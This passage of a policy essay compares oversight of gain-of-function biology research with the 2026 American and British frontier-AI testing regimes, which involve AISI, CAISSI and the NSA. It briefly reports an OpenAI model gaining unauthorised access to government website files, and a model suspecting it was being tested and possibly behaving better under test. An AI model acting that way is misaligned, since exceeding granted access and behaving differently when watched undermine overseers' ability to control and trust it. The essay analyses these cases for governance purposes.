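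Some scientists who wanted stricter rules dislike the policy. 虎嗅网 quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long favoured more regulation, as saying that it could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought the policy was meant to frighten people away from infectious-disease research altogether. That is a harsh reading of the motive, but the penalties do give cautious scientists a reason to choose another subject. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

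The argument for a broad definition is that nobody can list in advance every microbe that might become dangerous, and a list of 15 would have missed a new coronavirus. A broad definition still needs detailed guidance. The policy gives agencies 180 days to write this guidance in one passage and 120 days in another. The shorter deadline passed on 17 November 2026, apparently without any guidance from the NIH. The NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that flagged projects will stay paused until its requirements are ready.

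### Who decided, and what outsiders could check

Until 2026 the NIH had conflicting jobs. It paid for much of the research, supplied the advisory board's staff, and decided which proposals to send for special review under the 2017 framework. An agency that has funded a scientist for years has some interest in concluding that the work is safe. The NSA's role in running the process for software flaws creates a similar conflict, but with spying instead of science funding. A 2024 bill by Senator Rand Paul proposed creating an independent board and requiring agencies to get its approval before funding such research.

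The new national body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report every year on its recommendations. The 2017 committee did none of this. It approved further bird-flu work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's groups, and the public learned of this in February 2019 only because the journal *Science* found out and reported it. On paper, the 2026 system is more open than the one it replaced, but a committee appointed by the applicant's own institution still makes the first judgement.

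Security officials also have a larger role than before. The new body includes experts in law enforcement and national security, and it must let intelligence and defence agencies contribute information. The president's national security adviser receives yearly reports on the projects it reviews. If an intelligence agency's secret warning contributes to a proposal's rejection, the applicant may never learn the reason, and the annual report can omit it.

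Nobody seems to have tested the predictions made in 2011 and 2012. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused the bird-flu papers, but fourteen years without known misuse is weak evidence about a danger that everyone expected to be rare. The benefits are a little easier to see. When H5N1 was detected in American dairy cattle in March 2024, scientists searched its genome for changes known to help the virus adapt to mammals, much as the papers' defenders had predicted. By then the virus had probably been spreading among cattle for months, which supports Osterholm's argument. The 2026 policy requires a general review at least every four years but does not require anyone to compare the harms and benefits that reviewers predicted for a project with what followed.

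## Frontier AI testing and the security agencies, 2023 to 2026

The United States kept most decisions about risky biology in its health department, but at first it gave frontier AI testing to a standards body. Britain gave the same job to its science department. Frontier AI evaluations test whether the most capable models can do something dangerous, such as break into a network or help someone make a weapon, often before companies release them. Both countries' testing institutes still exist, but in June 2026 President Trump gave the NSA the main decision in a new American testing scheme.

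### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). His department said the institute would focus on crime and national security and would not deal with free speech or decide what counts as bias. AISI also formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The new name emphasised security, but AISI stayed in the science department.

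AISI continued to study dangers that don't involve criminals or enemies. On 30 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) about loss of control, the possibility that people might no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system. They were "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They had no reliable evidence that these techniques would work on much more capable systems, and companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models.

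Few government bodies have warned a head of government so publicly about a danger that may never arrive. But the Prime Minister had asked AISI to publish the letter, so its publication does not show whether AISI could publish such a finding against a minister's wishes. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* records this request and his plan to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027.

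### From the US Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute also began in 2023, inside NIST, the standards body whose deference to the NSA had let Dual_EC into a federal standard. In November 2024 the institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS to bring in other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories among the first members. Chaired by the institute, they would develop tests together and try to make models misbehave. A weapons laboratory could therefore contribute its knowledge without taking over the testing.

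In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to work with the intelligence agencies on methods. Loss of control was harder to demonstrate at the time, so the new mandate gave the centre less reason to study it.

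By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Companies often gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what a model could do as well as what it would refuse. The agreements also allowed staff from several agencies to test models in classified facilities.

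CAISI was not especially open even then. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre also receives only about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026).

CAISI changed its name again in late September 2026, when Trump ordered departments to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order's stated reason is that the new term better reflects the systems' "rapidly advancing capabilities", but for now the order defines it as covering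 the same technology as before.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns that the order would make American companies less competitive. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model and the final version cut this to 30.

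The text that the White House issued gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the scheme, in consultation with NIST and others. It works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities and choose a threshold score.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War. A model that meets the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model".
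4. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can use the model early to secure their systems.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models. It requires the government to protect developers' secrets. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, helps design the scheme, but the NSA director does not have to consult anyone from the department about a particular model. The tests cover only hacking, so a model would not meet the threshold just because it could help someone make a pathogen or because nobody could reliably control it.

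The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if the threshold is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. It adds that hackers might target the sensitive details about models that the government holds. The NSA has lost sensitive material before, when the Shadow Brokers published its hacking tools.

Companies may feel they have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies, since the government's restrictions on Anthropic give other developers a good reason to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that earlier in 2026 the government also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign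 national.

### The halt to public assessments

About a week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect. The story, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies mostly on unnamed sources. They said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials and that CAISI was still testing models internally. The White House had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the three agreements in May. In April, it had asked the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days into the job.

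Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over testing, and others were annoyed that the order seemed to create a new group to do CAISI's job. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. If the account is right, a White House office silenced the testers, and there is no public evidence that the NSA asked for this. Political officials had also acted against civilian agencies when Trump fired the head of CISA and when a German minister removed the head of the BSI.

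CAISI has partly resumed its public work. On 23 July, CAISI and AISI published a joint study of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a software flaw and measures how often it can develop a complete working attack. The study includes a margin of error for each ExploitBench score, which helps outsiders judge the result. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while unnamed leading American models averaged 76.2%.

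On 24 November CAISSI published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The public can comment until 22 February 2027. These publications are useful, but the July assessment concerned a Chinese model and the November draft concerns method, so neither shows whether CAISSI may again publish a full assessment of an American model. Such an assessment is more likely to embarrass an American company or the White House.

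The centre may also be moving closer to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of the centre's senior officials would transfer there. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, though CAISI would formally remain part of the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre.

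### The NSA's wish for "all the models" and Clayton's task force

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA wanted access partly to speed up its own use of AI. Kosiba said people would always check the results to ensure the agency complied with the law. He did not name any companies or confirm that the NSA had received an unreleased model.

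The same month, the White House told developers that the scheme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A test before release would matter most for these models, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and has 120 days to make recommendations on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies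 report hacks.

So far the group has worked on policy, and there is no sign that it tests models. On 9 October it said that developers must report security incidents. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, wrote that the group was concentrating on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly, which is closer to regulation than to intelligence work. Clayton's appointment is still a sign that the administration thinks AI policy belongs with the security agencies, since the president could have chosen the commerce secretary or his science adviser.

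### Restrictions on British testers

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave access only to American organisations, as De Zoete told a parliamentary committee. AISI had tested the company's earlier models before release, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says Anthropic had never left it out before. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

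Later that month Politico reported that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. That is a reasonable aim if a model can find flaws in those systems. But the request also affected AISI, which had about eight times CAISSI's budget and had worked with CAISSI on Kimi K3 two months earlier.

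On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters summary carried by the Straits Times, mentions no conditions, and representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so it is unclear whether American testers must still go first. The administration could presumably make the same request again, since no published agreement seems to prevent it.

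### The case for security agencies

By the end of 2026, governments had three arrangements for testing American models, all of which depended on the companies' cooperation.

| | AISI | CAISSI | Scheme under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | British science department | US Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Dangers covered | Several, including hacking and loss of control | Mainly hacking and biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
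| Who judges a model | AISI's researchers | The centre's staff, with help from other agencies | The director of the NSA |
| Public results | Published assessments | Stopped in June 2026, partly resumed in July | Classified, shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

Supporters of a larger role for security agencies can point to the agencies' knowledge of weapons. American law treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, so a tester without a clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct. In 2025 Anthropic built a filter for nuclear questions with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American arsenal. The agency supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic could not have produced from public sources with the same confidence. Anthropic said the filter sorted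 test conversations correctly about 96% of the time.

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, made a version of this argument when she announced TRAINS. She wanted to unite the government's national security and AI expertise. But the taskforce had a civilian chair, so her argument supports giving security agencies a part in the testing without requiring that they lead it.

In *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA emphasises threat intelligence, arguing that adversaries are already developing ways to attack AI systems and that its "deep technical expertise and extensive threat insights" let it anticipate new risks. The centre's job is to protect AI systems, not to test what they can do, but the same intelligence would help testers. An agency that watches foreign hackers knows which attacks they attempt and where they get stuck, and can design tests to match.

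On 8 September, the FBI, the NSA and CISA warned that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The technique, called distillation, involves training one model on another's answers. A standards body would have trouble discovering such a campaign without the agencies' intelligence. But the agencies announced their finding in public, so a civilian tester could use it too.

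Testing dangerous models also requires staff with security clearances and protected computers. A version of a model without its safeguards would be worth stealing, and a detailed list of successful attacks would show criminals how to repeat them. NIST evidently accepted this when it arranged for tests in classified facilities. But it had made those arrangements a month before Trump signed the order, so CAISI already had a way to do secret work. Its small budget was probably a greater obstacle, and Congress could increase that without moving the testing to another agency.

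### The case against

Mingyan Liu makes the most detailed published criticism of the order in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). She objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with "no outside validation", so nobody with the right expertise can catch a mistake in the tests. She also complains that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a company that doesn't get early access cannot know why.

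Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

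Her plan would be a clear improvement, and it accepts that some tests must stay secret. But the assessors would depend on contracts from the department that contains the NSA. The National Research Council was in a stronger position when it reviewed the bioterrorism risk assessment, because Homeland Security could not easily punish it for a negative review. Its committee found mathematical mistakes that Homeland Security and its contractors had missed.

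The *Wall Street Journal* cites unnamed analysts who expect the public and other researchers to see fewer findings if security agencies gain more control. OpenAI also wants to preserve the civilian centre, CAISI. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that CAISI could do sophisticated tests and had good relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI has an interest here, since a developer may expect more lenient treatment from a small office it already knows. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, worries instead that overzealous testing could slow down new models whichever agency runs it.

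Foreign specialists could also lose access. An international network of ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, shares testing methods. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul, held around the time the network completed its first guide to good practice. CAISSI can compare its methods with other members' because its own are mostly unclassified. The NSA cannot do the same with a secret benchmark unless it clears the foreign testers or declassifies part of the benchmark.

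Another objection is that security agencies look for enemies and neglect harm that no enemy intends. The Congressional Research Service comes close to this objection when it describes the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. But it does not call the shift neglect.

The NSA defines its subject more broadly than this objection assumes. It describes the aim as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which could include loss of control, though the dangers it then lists are attacks, thefts and damage. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also tells national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are steerable and controllable, so security officials have a reason to care about control of the systems they use. The tests under Order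 14409 leave out control, because they count only a model's hacking score.

### Companies build and hold the systems

The NSA found the EternalBlue flaw itself and GCHQ's own staff invented public-key encryption, so both agencies could keep their discoveries secret. AI companies build the models, run them on computers they control, and usually know about a new ability before any agency does. They also employ their own testers and can publish the results. An intelligence agency would therefore find it much harder to keep a new AI ability secret by itself.

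This difference weakens the analogy with the NSA and GCHQ's secrets, and makes Britain's inspection of Huawei the closer precedent. Those inspectors also needed the company's cooperation, and Huawei paid for the laboratory. They still published harsh findings, because British telephone companies were waiting for the results and the oversight board had to report every year, a duty the American order does not create.

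However, private ownership protects openness less than it seems to. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so the White House could restrict British testing by asking two of them. Outsiders also lack the versions of models that government testers receive. Matt Blaze found the flaw in the Clipper system using a prototype card that worked like the finished product. A university researcher testing a released AI model, by contrast, has to get past its safeguards first and may never learn what it could do without them.

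### One model for attack and defence

AI makes the equities problem more serious. An agency that knows of a software flaw can use it or report it. A model that finds flaws can produce many thousands of them, as Project Glasswing showed, and the same search helps both attackers and defenders.

Under the order, the NSA could get access to a covered model up to 30 days before the trusted partners who would use it for defence. The agency needs to try the model on real software to judge its hacking abilities, and it may find new flaws in the process. It would then have to decide whether to report them. The head start is short compared with the five years the NSA kept EternalBlue secret, but the agency could keep a flaw it found secret long after the 30 days ended.

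The order also gives the NSA an interest in a low threshold, because the government can ask for early access to any model that the agency's director decides meets it. The scheme is voluntary, which limits this incentive, since developers might leave if the agency claimed every model. Still, the person who decides whether a model is dangerous enough to hand over should preferably not work for an agency that wants to use it.

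The difference therefore strengthens the analogy with the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The order requires the NSA's director to consult other officials about a model, but they have no vote, unlike the members of the Equities Review Board. The order does help defenders by planning for trusted partners to receive models before the public does. It is unclear from the precedents how well this early access will work, because no agency has had to share a tool this general.

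### Loss of control involves no adversary

In September 2026 the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. As far as is publicly known, no foreign government or criminal had directed it. Intelligence agencies could not have predicted this by watching Australia's enemies. Investigators would have to study how OpenAI trained the model and what limits it set, and most of the people who understand those subjects work for AI companies or universities and lack security clearances.

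This weakens the analogy with most of the precedents. The biodefense programme spent billions of dollars preparing for a possible attack, and the select agent rules are meant to keep pathogens from people who would misuse them. Secrecy made sense in both cases because an attacker could learn from what the government published. If the danger is that engineers have misunderstood their own system, publishing the evidence lets more people find the mistake.

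Accidents in high-containment laboratories are a better guide. Better intelligence about terrorists would not have stopped Dugway's vetted staff from sending out live anthrax, and an outside laboratory discovered the error. AI developers similarly need outsiders to repeat their tests, especially as AISI has found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on much stronger systems.

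An AI system, unlike a dish of bacteria, can react to being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during a test that it suspected it was being tested. A model that suspects this might behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Developers could also train a model on published test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make its scores meaningless. Testers therefore have good reason to keep some questions private, but they do not need an intelligence agency to do so. They can publish the method and old questions and hold back the new ones, as an examination board does.

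### Capabilities change within months

DES remained a federal standard for more than twenty years, and officials review the select agent list at least every two years. AI models go out of date much faster. The Korea Times reports that one independent ranking placed Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026, shortly after its release. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth. By the time someone read CAISI and AISI's assessment of Kimi K3 two months late, several newer models had already overtaken it.

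The speed of change in AI weakens the argument for long secrecy. GCHQ kept its work on public-key encryption secret for 21 years after academics had published the same idea. The details of a model's new hacking ability may need to stay secret while defenders fix the flaws it exposes. But if rival companies can match that ability within a year, keeping the whole assessment secret for longer protects very little. An agency could set an early declassification date when it writes the assessment, then withhold only the parts that would still help an attacker.

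Fast change also makes slow review more harmful, which strengthens another part of the analogy. The National Research Council's criticism of the bioterrorism risk assessment waited eight months for release. A delay that long could now span several generations of models. Even the open process is slow by this standard, because the comment period for CAISSI's draft on uplift lasts 90 days, three times as long as the NSA would get to examine a model.

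A government could reduce the delay by choosing outside reviewers in advance. The reviewers could obtain clearances and agree on a method before a model arrived, then check the first results within the 30 days. Testers working that fast would probably make more mistakes, as Homeland Security did when it installed BioWatch in a hurry. But they could also correct those mistakes sooner, because the next model would be ready to test within months.
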